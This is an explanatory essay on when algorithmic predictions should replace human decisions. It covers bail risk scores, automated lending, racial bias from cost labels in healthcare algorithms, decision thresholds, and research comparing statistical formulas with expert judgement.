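# When Algorithmic Predictions Should Replace Human Decisions: Accuracy, Discrimination and Interpretability

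## Decisions that depend on a prediction

A prediction-based decision is a choice whose best answer depends on an outcome that nobody knows yet. Courts, lenders, hospitals and employers make such choices every day, and for a long time they relied mostly on judgement and experience. Statistical tools now supply the prediction in many cases, and in some the tool's output determines the decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which over 60% of Americans lived in places whose courts used such tools.

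Police in the United States have arrested a man for burglary, and his trial is months away. At his bail hearing, a judge must decide whether to release him, with or without conditions such as regular check-ins, or keep him in jail. The law presumes him innocent, so the decision depends largely on whether he will come back to court and stay out of trouble until then. In many courts the judge receives scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures built from about 750,000 past cases. The score for missed court dates uses four facts, with points listed in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A charge already pending at the time of arrest adds one point, and so does any earlier conviction. One missed hearing in the past two years adds two points, two or more add four, and an older missed hearing adds one. If this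 man has a pending charge, a conviction and one recent missed hearing, he has 4 points out of 7, which the tool converts to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, studied about 10,900 felony cases in two New Mexico court districts. Of the 1,200 people there with a score of 4, about 37% did not appear in court.

When a woman applies to an online lender for an $8,000 loan, the lender wants to know whether she will repay it. Unlike in the judge's case, there may be no person making the decision. Upstart, an American company whose software assesses borrowers for lenders, reported in February 2026 that more than 90% of its loans were fully automated, with no human intervention on Upstart's side.

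### Umbrellas and rain dances

Economists who study policy mostly ask what causes what, but Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* that many decisions need a prediction instead. They imagine two officials who would both benefit from data on rain. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which depends on the causal question of whether dancing makes it rain. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. This official needs only the chance of rain, because an umbrella has no effect on the weather.

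In their notation the decision is X₀, the outcome is Y, and π is the payoff, which depends on both. The gain from changing the decision a little has two parts:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct value of the decision at a given outcome (how much good an umbrella does in this much rain), so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The second is the value the decision adds by changing the outcome, which requires a causal estimate. An umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and only the first term remains. A rain dance is useful only if it brings rain, so its first term is zero and all its value is in the second.

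Kleinberg and colleagues use hip and knee replacement among older Americans as their example. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it benefits only patients who live long enough to enjoy the result. They trained a model on the insurance records of 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables that predate the surgery, to predict death between one and twelve months after the operation. They then tested it on 32,695 other patients. About 4% of all patients died in that window, so the surgery looks sensible on average. Among the 10% of patients the model ranked as riskiest, 24% died.

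Kleinberg and colleagues also count bail as an umbrella problem, which seems broadly right for the choice between jail and release. A man in jail will commit no burglaries in town next week, so the unknown is what he would do if released. Supervision is different because its effect is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues point out that courts use the same risk scores to decide who should report to an officer or wear a monitor, and that the evidence on whether such programmes work is mixed. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) reports that in bail decisions, judges in Multnomah County, Oregon, use the PSA only to set how closely to monitor the people they release, not to decide whom to detain or release. A high score identifies people who are likely to miss court, but they may not be the same people whom a weekly phone call would bring to court. Similarly, whether to lend at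 all is close to an umbrella problem, but what interest rate to charge is not, since a larger monthly payment can itself push a borrower into default.

### Turning a score into a decision

To turn a predicted probability into a decision, someone has to set a threshold, the probability at which the decision changes. Suppose that failing to act on a person who goes on to have the bad outcome (a miss) does four times as much harm as acting on a person who would have been fine (a false alarm). If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and the person's probability of the bad outcome is p, the average harm is 4p from not acting and 1 − p from acting. Acting does less harm when 4p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p exceeds 1/(1+4), or 20%. In general, the threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms of a false alarm and a miss. This calculation assumes that correct decisions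 do no harm and that the predicted probability is accurate.

In the New Mexico data, the number of people a court would act on depends heavily on that ratio. The share of people who missed court was 10% at score 1, 17% at score 2, 27% at score 3, 37% at score 4, 50% at score 5 and 51.5% at score 6. At four to one, a court would act on everyone with a score of 3 or higher, which is 45% of the cases. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%, and only score 6 exceeds it, which is under 7% of the cases. The man at the bail hearing, who scored 4, is above the first threshold but well below the second.

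The number four is a judgment about how bad it is to restrict someone who would have come to court anyway, compared with how bad a missed hearing is. Data can't settle it, and people can disagree about it while agreeing on every probability. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in the courts, therefore call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. The threshold also depends on the action being considered. A text-message reminder wastes almost nothing on someone who didn't need it, while a month in jail can make a person lose their job, so one score may reasonably have several thresholds.

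The surgery example involves the same kind of trade-off. In a simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues reassigned operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to others who were eligible. Across Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, this would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for patients who stood to benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four for each futile operation averted. The model's predictions are not enough to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

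Thresholds often come from budgets, as when a programme with 200 places takes the people with the 200 highest scores. Courts that use the PSA write local tables that turn scores into release conditions, so the same score can lead to different conditions in different places, as Severson and colleagues note. One such table has circulated widely among American courts, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear how its cut-offs were chosen.

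### Measuring a prediction

The first thing to check about any tool is its label, the recorded outcome it predicts. The PSA predicts arrests, not crimes, so an unsolved burglary counts as a success and a mistaken arrest counts as a failure.

The PSA also has a yes-or-no flag for people at raised risk of arrest for a violent offence before trial. Severson and colleagues report the rates of such arrests among people with and without the flag. The counts below are calculated from those rates and are subject to rounding.

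| | Violent arrest | No violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 176 | 1,212 | 1,388 |
| No flag | 446 | 9,038 | 9,484 |
| Total | 622 | 10,250 | 10,872 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the outcome, here 622 of 10,872, or just under 6%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags, here 1,212 of 10,250, or about 12%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses, here 446 of 622, or about 72%.

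The tool's raw accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, is 85%. A rule that flags nobody would be useless, but it would have an accuracy of 94% because the outcome is so rare.

Of the people with a flag, 12.7% had a violent arrest. That is below the 20% threshold, so a court that considers a missed violent arrest four times as bad as a false alarm would do better to ignore the flag. Acting on the flag makes sense only if a missed violent arrest is at least about seven times as bad. That view is easy to hold if acting means a weekly phone call, but contestable if it means jail.

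To compare tools without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In New Mexico, the PSA's AUC was 0.713 for missed court dates, 0.678 for new arrests and 0.584 for the violence flag. The first two are ordinary for the field. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 across six pretrial tools. In Multnomah County, the violence flag's AUC was only 0.524, and the county had already chosen to leave the flag out of the reports that judges see.

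The AUC measures only how well a tool's scores rank people. If every probability were halved, the AUC would stay the same, but every decision based on a 20% threshold would be suspect. The threshold calculation depends heavily on calibration, which means that about 30% of people with a score of 30% turn out to have the outcome. The PSA's six-point scores are not probabilities, so a court has to use local data to find out how often people with each score have the outcome. At score 6, 51.5% of people missed court in New Mexico, against 43.2% in Multnomah County, where Lovins and Magnuson studied misdemeanours as well as felonies and counted only absences that led to a warrant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report calibration.

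### The range of tools

The word "algorithm" covers very different tools. Some are points tables like the PSA, which anyone could add up on paper, although Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand, to avoid human error. The PSA's weights appear to have been taken from a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes, and rounded to whole numbers. Most risk tools in criminal justice are of this older statistical kind, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who could identify only one working system built on more advanced machine learning, the Pennsylvania parole board's random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees.

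Ordinary regression picks the formula that most closely fits past cases, so with many variables it also fits chance patterns in the sample. Machine-learning methods limit this by adding a penalty for complexity. They fit the model on most of the data using penalties of different sizes, then keep the one that gives the best predictions on the rest. This lets them handle thousands of variables, as in the surgery study. The gains tend to be largest with images, sound and text, whereas a court file usually contains little more than age, charges and criminal history. Hospitals have richer records, and many use machine-learned warnings for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But more data has not guaranteed good results. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of one widely used product, the Epic Sepsis Model, which found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising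 alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

Language models, which learn from large bodies of text, are at the far end of the range. They can use letters and case notes, which don't fit in a points table.

### Assisting and replacing

An algorithm, however simple or elaborate, assists when a person sees its output and then decides, and it replaces the person when its output settles the case. The PSA, which was in use in 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts by December 2025, assists judges, and its publishers state that it "does not replace judicial discretion". Sepsis alerts also assist, since a nurse or doctor chooses how to respond. Upstart's automated approvals replace human decisions, at least those of the company's own staff.

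Some systems are meant to assist a human at first and later make the decisions themselves. In 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 only afterwards, so the agent becomes the decision-maker at the 251st patient. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own, so the state has started an independent review.

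Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) write in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that algorithms "aid, or in some cases supplant" human decision-making, and they name three things that people want from such algorithms: prediction quality, equity and interpretability. Most of the measures above concern prediction quality. Equity matters because people from poorer schools and neighbourhoods often look worse on the variables that go into a score, and an algorithm might entrench that disadvantage or help to reduce it. Interpretability matters both to the official who uses a score and to the person it affects. The man at the bail hearing can check his own four points, but a borrower whose score comes from a model with thousands of variables has no comparable way to check it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their definitions, simplifying a rule sacrifices equity as well as accuracy, although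 many people expect interpretability and equity to go together because a simple rule is easier to inspect for bias.

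## The argument for handing a decision to an algorithm

When a lender lets software approve loans, it relies on more than the accuracy of the software. The argument for letting an algorithm replace a person has six premises:

1. The right decision turns on a prediction.
2. The label stands for what matters.
3. The algorithm predicts it better than the people who now decide.
4. Letting the algorithm decide does better than letting it advise.
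5. The algorithm treats groups no worse than those people do.
6. The people it affects still get the explanation and hearing due to them.

If all six premises are true of a decision, there is little reason for a person to keep making it. If only premise 4 is false, the algorithm should advise the person who decides. It is more serious if premise 1 or 2 is false, because a more accurate model can't fix that. This section covers those two premises, and later sections cover the other four in turn.

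### Aims that the prediction leaves out

A prediction can settle a decision only if the predicted outcome covers everything the decision-maker is rightly trying to achieve. Decisions often have other aims, known as omitted payoffs. Suppose a firm hires salespeople by predicted sales. One applicant would close 100 sales a year and another 90, but the first is so unpleasant to work with that colleagues would together close 15 fewer. A model that correctly predicts individual sales ranks the first applicant higher, and hiring that applicant leaves the firm 5 sales a year worse off. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses sales jobs to make the same point.

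Omitted payoffs can also make people look worse at predicting than they are. If a manager hires the second applicant, anyone who checks only individual sales will count the choice as a mistake. A study of bail decisions, covered below, therefore also compares its algorithm with judges on other outcomes that judges may care about.

Officials can add a missing aim to a formula, but they must then decide how much weight to give it. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, the United States prioritized people by broad categories, with health workers among the first and older people ahead of younger ones, though it could have ranked people by their predicted risk of death. Wang and colleagues argue that health workers were given priority partly because they deserved it for working in danger, and that the public could understand and debate a rule like this.

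However, an omitted payoff counts against an algorithm only if the aim is a good one, and some aims in existing rules are not worth keeping. Liu and colleagues describe research on housing vouchers, where the priority categories mixed health needs with local ties and traditional ideas about the "deserving poor".

### Who is at risk and who would benefit

*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) reports that over half of American public schools use early-warning systems to predict which students will drop out. The schools want to give scarce counselling or tutoring to the students who need it most. But as Wang and colleagues point out, a student may be very likely to leave because the family is moving to another city, and tutoring will do little about that.

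Suppose this student has a 20% chance of graduating without tutoring and 22% with it. A classmate who is struggling with the work has a 50% chance without tutoring and 70% with it. If the school has one tutoring place and gives it to the student at higher risk, it raises that student's chance of graduating by 2 percentage points, when it could have raised the classmate's by 20. In the notation of causal inference, the benefit is w = y(1) − y(0), the outcome with tutoring minus the outcome without it. The school needs to know w to decide which student to tutor, but a risk score estimates only y(0).

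Ranking people by risk still works if benefit rises with risk. If a vaccine halves everyone's risk of death, it lowers a 20% risk by 10 percentage points and a 4% risk by 2, so the people at highest risk should get it first. Jail, whatever harm it does, prevents nearly all missed hearings, so it also prevents the most among the people most likely to miss them. Tutoring, job training and supervision may not follow the same pattern.

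The results of real programmes are mixed. Liu and colleagues report that an observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings suggested weak effects or none. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that an advising programme that used student data raised graduation by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the predictions and the advising together, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed. The result is consistent with the view that a warning helps only when it leads to useful action.

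Predictions also describe risk under current practice, so they can mislead anyone who plans to change that practice. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the score to send these patients home would remove the care that had kept their risk low.

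### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about them based on the prediction. They consider such systems "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that the organisations that build and use a system should have to justify it in advance. At present, critics have to show that it does harm.

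They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 potential examples and chose eight to study closely because of their reach and the severity of their effects. The eight include Upstart's lending model and COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to predict reoffending. The table matches their seven objections to the premises above.

| Objection | Example | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student who is moving away gets the tutoring | 1 |
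| The label differs from what matters | Courts want to predict crime but have records of arrests | 2 |
| The tool meets people unlike those in its training data | Some places that use the PSA have under a tenth of the violent reoffending in its training data | 3 |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Some crimes are spur-of-the-moment acts | 3 |
| People change their behaviour to get a better score | Defendants can guess which answers to the COMPAS questionnaire look bad | 3 |
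| Errors fall unequally on different groups, and technical fixes can't solve this | COMPAS has unequal false positive rates for Black and white defendants | 5 |
| People can't properly contest the result | Defendants can't correct errors in the criminal history that COMPAS uses | 6 |

Wang and colleagues considered seven objections to each of eight systems and found some evidence for all 56 combinations. In more than half of them, the evidence is partial or circumstantial. They plausibly attribute this to company secrecy and a shortage of research, but the case against some systems, such as the life-insurance model Velogica, is still much weaker than the case against COMPAS.

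On premise 1, Wang and colleagues disagree with Kleinberg and colleagues, who consider umbrella-type problems common. Wang and colleagues say they have found no problem in which someone could choose the best intervention without a causal model. They apply this to hip and knee replacements, where two patients with the same risk of death may gain different amounts from surgery because one may have severe complications or take longer to recover. One may also be more willing to risk the operation.

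They concede that their objection is weaker if doctors reallocate operations only from the riskiest patients. This matters because a patient who will die within months can gain little from the operation, even if nobody knows how much other patients would gain. A prediction can therefore be nearly enough to decide extreme cases, but not those in the middle.

Many of the seven objections apply to human decisions too. A judge who relies on experience also has to guess at risk, often without knowing whom supervision would help. That experience comes from arrests and leaves out undetected crimes, and a defendant can't inspect the judge's hunch. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, and they accept that a system's legitimacy depends partly on the alternatives. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for the rules or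 discretion that an organisation would use if it had no model. An objection that applies equally to the model and to this alternative gives no reason to prefer either.

Some of the objections to predictive optimization apply less to human decision-makers. A counsellor can ask a student why they are thinking of leaving, and a judge can give weight to an aim that nobody wrote down. With predictive optimization, people have to do most of their deliberating about aims when they choose the label. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a formal model makes discrimination easier to see. They also suggest alternatives to both models and human discretion, including simple priority categories and lotteries among applicants who meet a minimum standard.

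The reply is a good argument against rejecting all such systems, but it does less against the demand for evidence. Wang and colleagues don't call for a total ban. They consider it fairly harmless for a travel agency to predict who wants a holiday, and they demand more justification when a government is deciding, when people have no choice, or when the decision imposes a burden such as jail. (Some moral objections to automated decisions would remain even if the system worked perfectly, and these belong with premise 6.)

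### Better predictions or more places

Even if a school can predict exactly who would benefit from tutoring, it may do more good by hiring another tutor than by improving the prediction. Perdomo compares the two options mathematically. In the model, a planner can help at most a share α of the population and wants the largest total benefit. The best policy is to estimate each person's benefit and help the people with the highest estimates until the places run out. Perdomo then defines the prediction-access ratio:

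PAR = (gain from slightly expanding access) / (gain from slightly improving prediction)

If benefits follow a normal distribution and a linear model, the ratio is γ/α, where α is the share of students a school can tutor and γ² is the share of the variation in benefit that its predictions explain. For example, suppose a school can tutor 1% of its students and its predictions explain 4% of the variation. Then γ is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.2/0.01, or 20, so a small increase in the share of students tutored does about 20 times as much good as an equal increase in γ. The school should therefore add places unless doing so costs more than 20 times as much as improving γ by the same amount. If it could already tutor 10% of its students, the ratio would be only 2.

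This happens because even a weak prediction puts many people who would benefit near the top of the list. When there are few places, most of these people miss out, so an extra place would go to one of them. A better prediction mainly changes which of them gets an existing place. Perdomo also finds that the ratio is almost always even higher for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone finds a job.

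The result applies only to help that benefits most of the people who might get it. Jail harms the person who is detained, so the formula can't be used to justify adding jail cells. The planner must also know what each option costs, and better prediction can be expensive because it often requires new surveys or medical tests. The model also assumes that the planner can estimate benefit directly, which the dropout example suggests is often the hard part.

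*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies programmes that aim to find the people in greatest need. It uses mathematical analysis and a real-world case to compare improving the predictive model with expanding the capacity to screen people, and concludes that prediction is not always the most important part of such programmes.

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show that when an agency serves people strictly in order of priority, relative gaps between groups can grow as resources shrink. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, with 30 people from the first group and 10 from the second in the top category and everyone else in a lower one. With 120 places, the agency serves the whole top category and half of the lower one, so 65% of the first group and 55% of the second get help.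 With 40 places, it serves only the top category, and the rates fall to 30% and 10%. The first group's rate is now three times the second's, up from about 1.2 times, although the agency treats everyone in a category alike. This wider gap may be fair if the categories reflect real need, but if they reflect a flawed label, scarcity makes the flaw more damaging.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

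The best-known evidence on premise 2 comes from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so many organisations use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

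The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for consideration, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with records of their later health and costs, so they could check the scores against both outcomes.

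The algorithm looked fair as a predictor of cost. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost an average of $5,147 a year, and White patients' care $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

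The difference arose because Black patients with the same number of chronic conditions cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, but some may have lacked transport or been unable to take time off work. Research has also found lower trust in the health system among Black patients and biased perceptions of them among doctors. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate the needs of Black patients.

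To measure the effect on who got help, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the next patients to be swapped were equally sick. The Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows the size of the gap, but it used patients' actual health, which is not available to any model in advance.

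A more realistic test was to train new models on different labels. The table describes the patients above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

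Each of the three labels is defensible. The programme exists partly to save money, and an actuaries' review of the ten most widely used algorithms judged them on cost. But changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the other columns changed much less. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

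Human involvement did very little to correct for the bad label in this study. Doctors could use their own judgement about whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have produced 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so the doctors were not solely responsible.

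Even a perfect measure of illness would not test premise 1. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. This assumption replaces a causal question (who would benefit most) with a prediction problem (who has the greatest needs).

### When more data makes a score worse

Developers often give a model all the data they have, on the theory that useful information will improve it and useless information will do no harm. The theory is broadly right if the label is accurate or its errors are random. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that it can fail if the errors are systematic.

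Their main example is neighbourhood as a predictor of crime. Suppose two people were each arrested twice last year. One lives where police catch half of all offences, so two arrests suggest 4 offences. The other lives where police catch a tenth, so two arrests suggest 20. Suppose the average for such people is 10 offences in both places, and each person's number of offences moves halfway towards that average next year. The first person will commit 7 offences and can expect 3.5 arrests, while the second will commit 15 and can expect only 1.5. A model that uses neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, so a court that treats arrests as a measure of crime will wrongly consider that person more dangerous. Without neighbourhood, the model would give both people the same score, which is less accurate about arrests but more accurate about crime.

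Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Developers should leave a variable out if, among people who are alike on the model's other variables, it is positively correlated with the label but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. Their simplest proof assumes that the variable enters the prediction linearly. Developers can easily calculate the first correlation, but they usually have to make an assumption about the second, because if they had data on the true outcome they would have used it as the label.

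Researchers compared two models for predicting reoffending, using records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows how many crimes these people went on to commit, the researchers simulated future offending under a range of assumptions. The simpler model was better if people from heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, and the fuller model was better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The simulations can't establish which is true, so the choice between the models depends on a belief about crime that arrest data can't test.

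In healthcare, the researchers could check their models against something closer to the true outcome. They used a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues, built to preserve patterns in the original, and trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 variables, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year and enrolled more Black patients. Anyone who compared the models only on how well they predicted cost could easily have chosen the worse one.

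Premise 2 is therefore stronger for some decisions than for others. A lender mostly cares about repayment, and its records show who repaid. A missed court date is also close to what a judge wants to prevent, but an arrest is a much less reliable measure of crime. Hospitals can often replace a poor label because they already hold data on patients' health. Courts can't do the same because they have no complete record of undetected crimes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that when a better label is too expensive to collect for everyone, developers should collect it for a smaller group and use it to decide which variables to keep. Where even that is impossible, they recommend testing the model under a wide range of plausible assumptions about how the label relates to the true outcome.

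## Whether algorithms predict better than people

Premise 3 is that the algorithm predicts the outcome better than the people who now decide. This is easiest to test when researchers eventually learn the outcome for everyone, because they can then score the algorithm and the people on the same cases.

Psychologists have run tests like this for most of a century. Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 of them in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, an expert judges the facts as a whole. In statistical (or mechanical) prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts, so the same facts always give the same forecast. In nearly every study, the rules predicted at least as well as the experts. In a 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that later studies had overwhelmingly found the same.

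Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate than expert judgment on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical rules were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%, and the rest were close to ties. Rules therefore usually match experts or modestly outperform them, and matching them is often enough to favour the rule, since it costs much less than an expert's time.

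The gap seems to be larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, found that forecasts were consistently worse when people combined the data in their heads, even if they knew the job and the organisation well. Combining the data mechanically improved predictions of job performance by more than 50%, according to the abstract, which Decision Science News reproduces.

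### Why crude formulas do well

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes asked how much the exact weights in a regression matter. Dawes and a colleague put all the facts on a common scale and decided only whether each should raise or lower the forecast. They then tried equal weights and 10,000 sets of random weights. The table shows the correlation between forecast and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

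| Forecast | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, by clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

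The "model of the judge" is a formula fitted to the judge's forecasts without using the outcomes, yet it predicts the outcomes better than the judge does. The usual explanation is that human judgment is noisy. People weigh the same facts differently from case to case, depending on factors such as the previous file or the time of day. Suppose a judge's forecasts are a steady policy plus random variation of equal variance. Their correlation with the outcome is then the policy's correlation divided by √2, so if the policy alone would correlate 0.50 with the outcome, the judge's forecasts correlate only about 0.35. The Illinois students' figures are close to this.

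Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, so noise is only part of the explanation. In these studies, the judges' steady policies seem to have contained little useful knowledge beyond whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. The exact weights matter surprisingly little. If X and Y are unrelated facts on the same scale, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. When there are few past cases, regression can even do worse than equal weights because it fits chance patterns. Dawes suggests that it needs as many as 15 or 20 cases per variable to do better.

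People still have to choose and record the facts that an algorithm uses. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings did not predict how long patients survived. A regression on the features they had coded did, which suggests that the doctors knew what to look for but were poor at combining what they saw into an overall rating.

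Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models of judges predict better than the judges themselves. In that study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time and the models of them 72% of the time, though a reanalysis that rescaled the data reversed this result. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right 80% of the time.

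### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which a person should depart from the formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a professor a high probability of going to the cinema on any Friday, and then we learn that the professor broke a leg this morning. Broken legs are too rare to be in the formula, but anyone can see that this one should override the prediction. This is the strongest form of private information, because it is easy to verify and its effect is nearly certain.

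People find too many reasons to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no forecasts right, and a person reverses 20 of them for reasons that turn out to be irrelevant. On average, 14 of those will have been right and 6 wrong, so the total falls to 62. Reversals improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the person picks. Experience may not teach people to pick such cases. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects poor tips from certain customers, serves them badly and so gets poor tips. People also remember the cases in which they beat the formula. One hospital stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had been shown to do better.

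Dawes's claim that clinical judgement had never beaten statistical prediction applied only when both sides used the same recorded facts. Doctors who examine a patient usually have more information than that, and the evidence from such cases is much less favourable to formulas. *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covered 31 studies of conditions such as blood clots, fractures and appendicitis. In 36 of 46 comparisons, rules and doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses, and in 9 of those the rule also raised fewer false alarms. In 8 comparisons the rule missed more diagnoses, and in the other 2 it missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

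Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences come from thresholds, because a doctor who is more afraid of missing a clot will send more healthy patients for scans. Of the 31 studies, 27 were at high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects, though one common flaw probably favoured the rules. Most of the rules were also simple statistical ones, so the review provides little evidence about newer systems that read scans or clinical notes. It still shows that the result from psychology doesn't automatically extend to an expert with the patient in the room.

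### Predicting re-arrest from a short description

The dispute reached criminal justice when Dressel and Farid (2018) published *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Florida. The descriptions gave only sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. After each forecast, participants learned whether the person had been re-arrested within two years. Participants were right 62% of the time, while COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that courts paid for, was right 65% of the time. The small difference cast doubt on the tool's value to courts.

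Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment's design had helped the participants by giving them prompt feedback and only five facts about each case. Judges rarely find out soon, if at all, whether a forecast was right, and court files contain much more information. They repeated the experiment with 645 people, gave feedback to only some of them, and added three other sets of cases.

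On the original cases, people again predicted almost as accurately as COMPAS, with or without feedback. They were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, against 65% for COMPAS. Feedback mattered much more when the outcome was rare. In a set of cases where only 11% of defendants were re-arrested for a violent crime, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, but so was a rule that always predicted no violent re-arrest. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. They predicted far too many violent re-arrests, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate.

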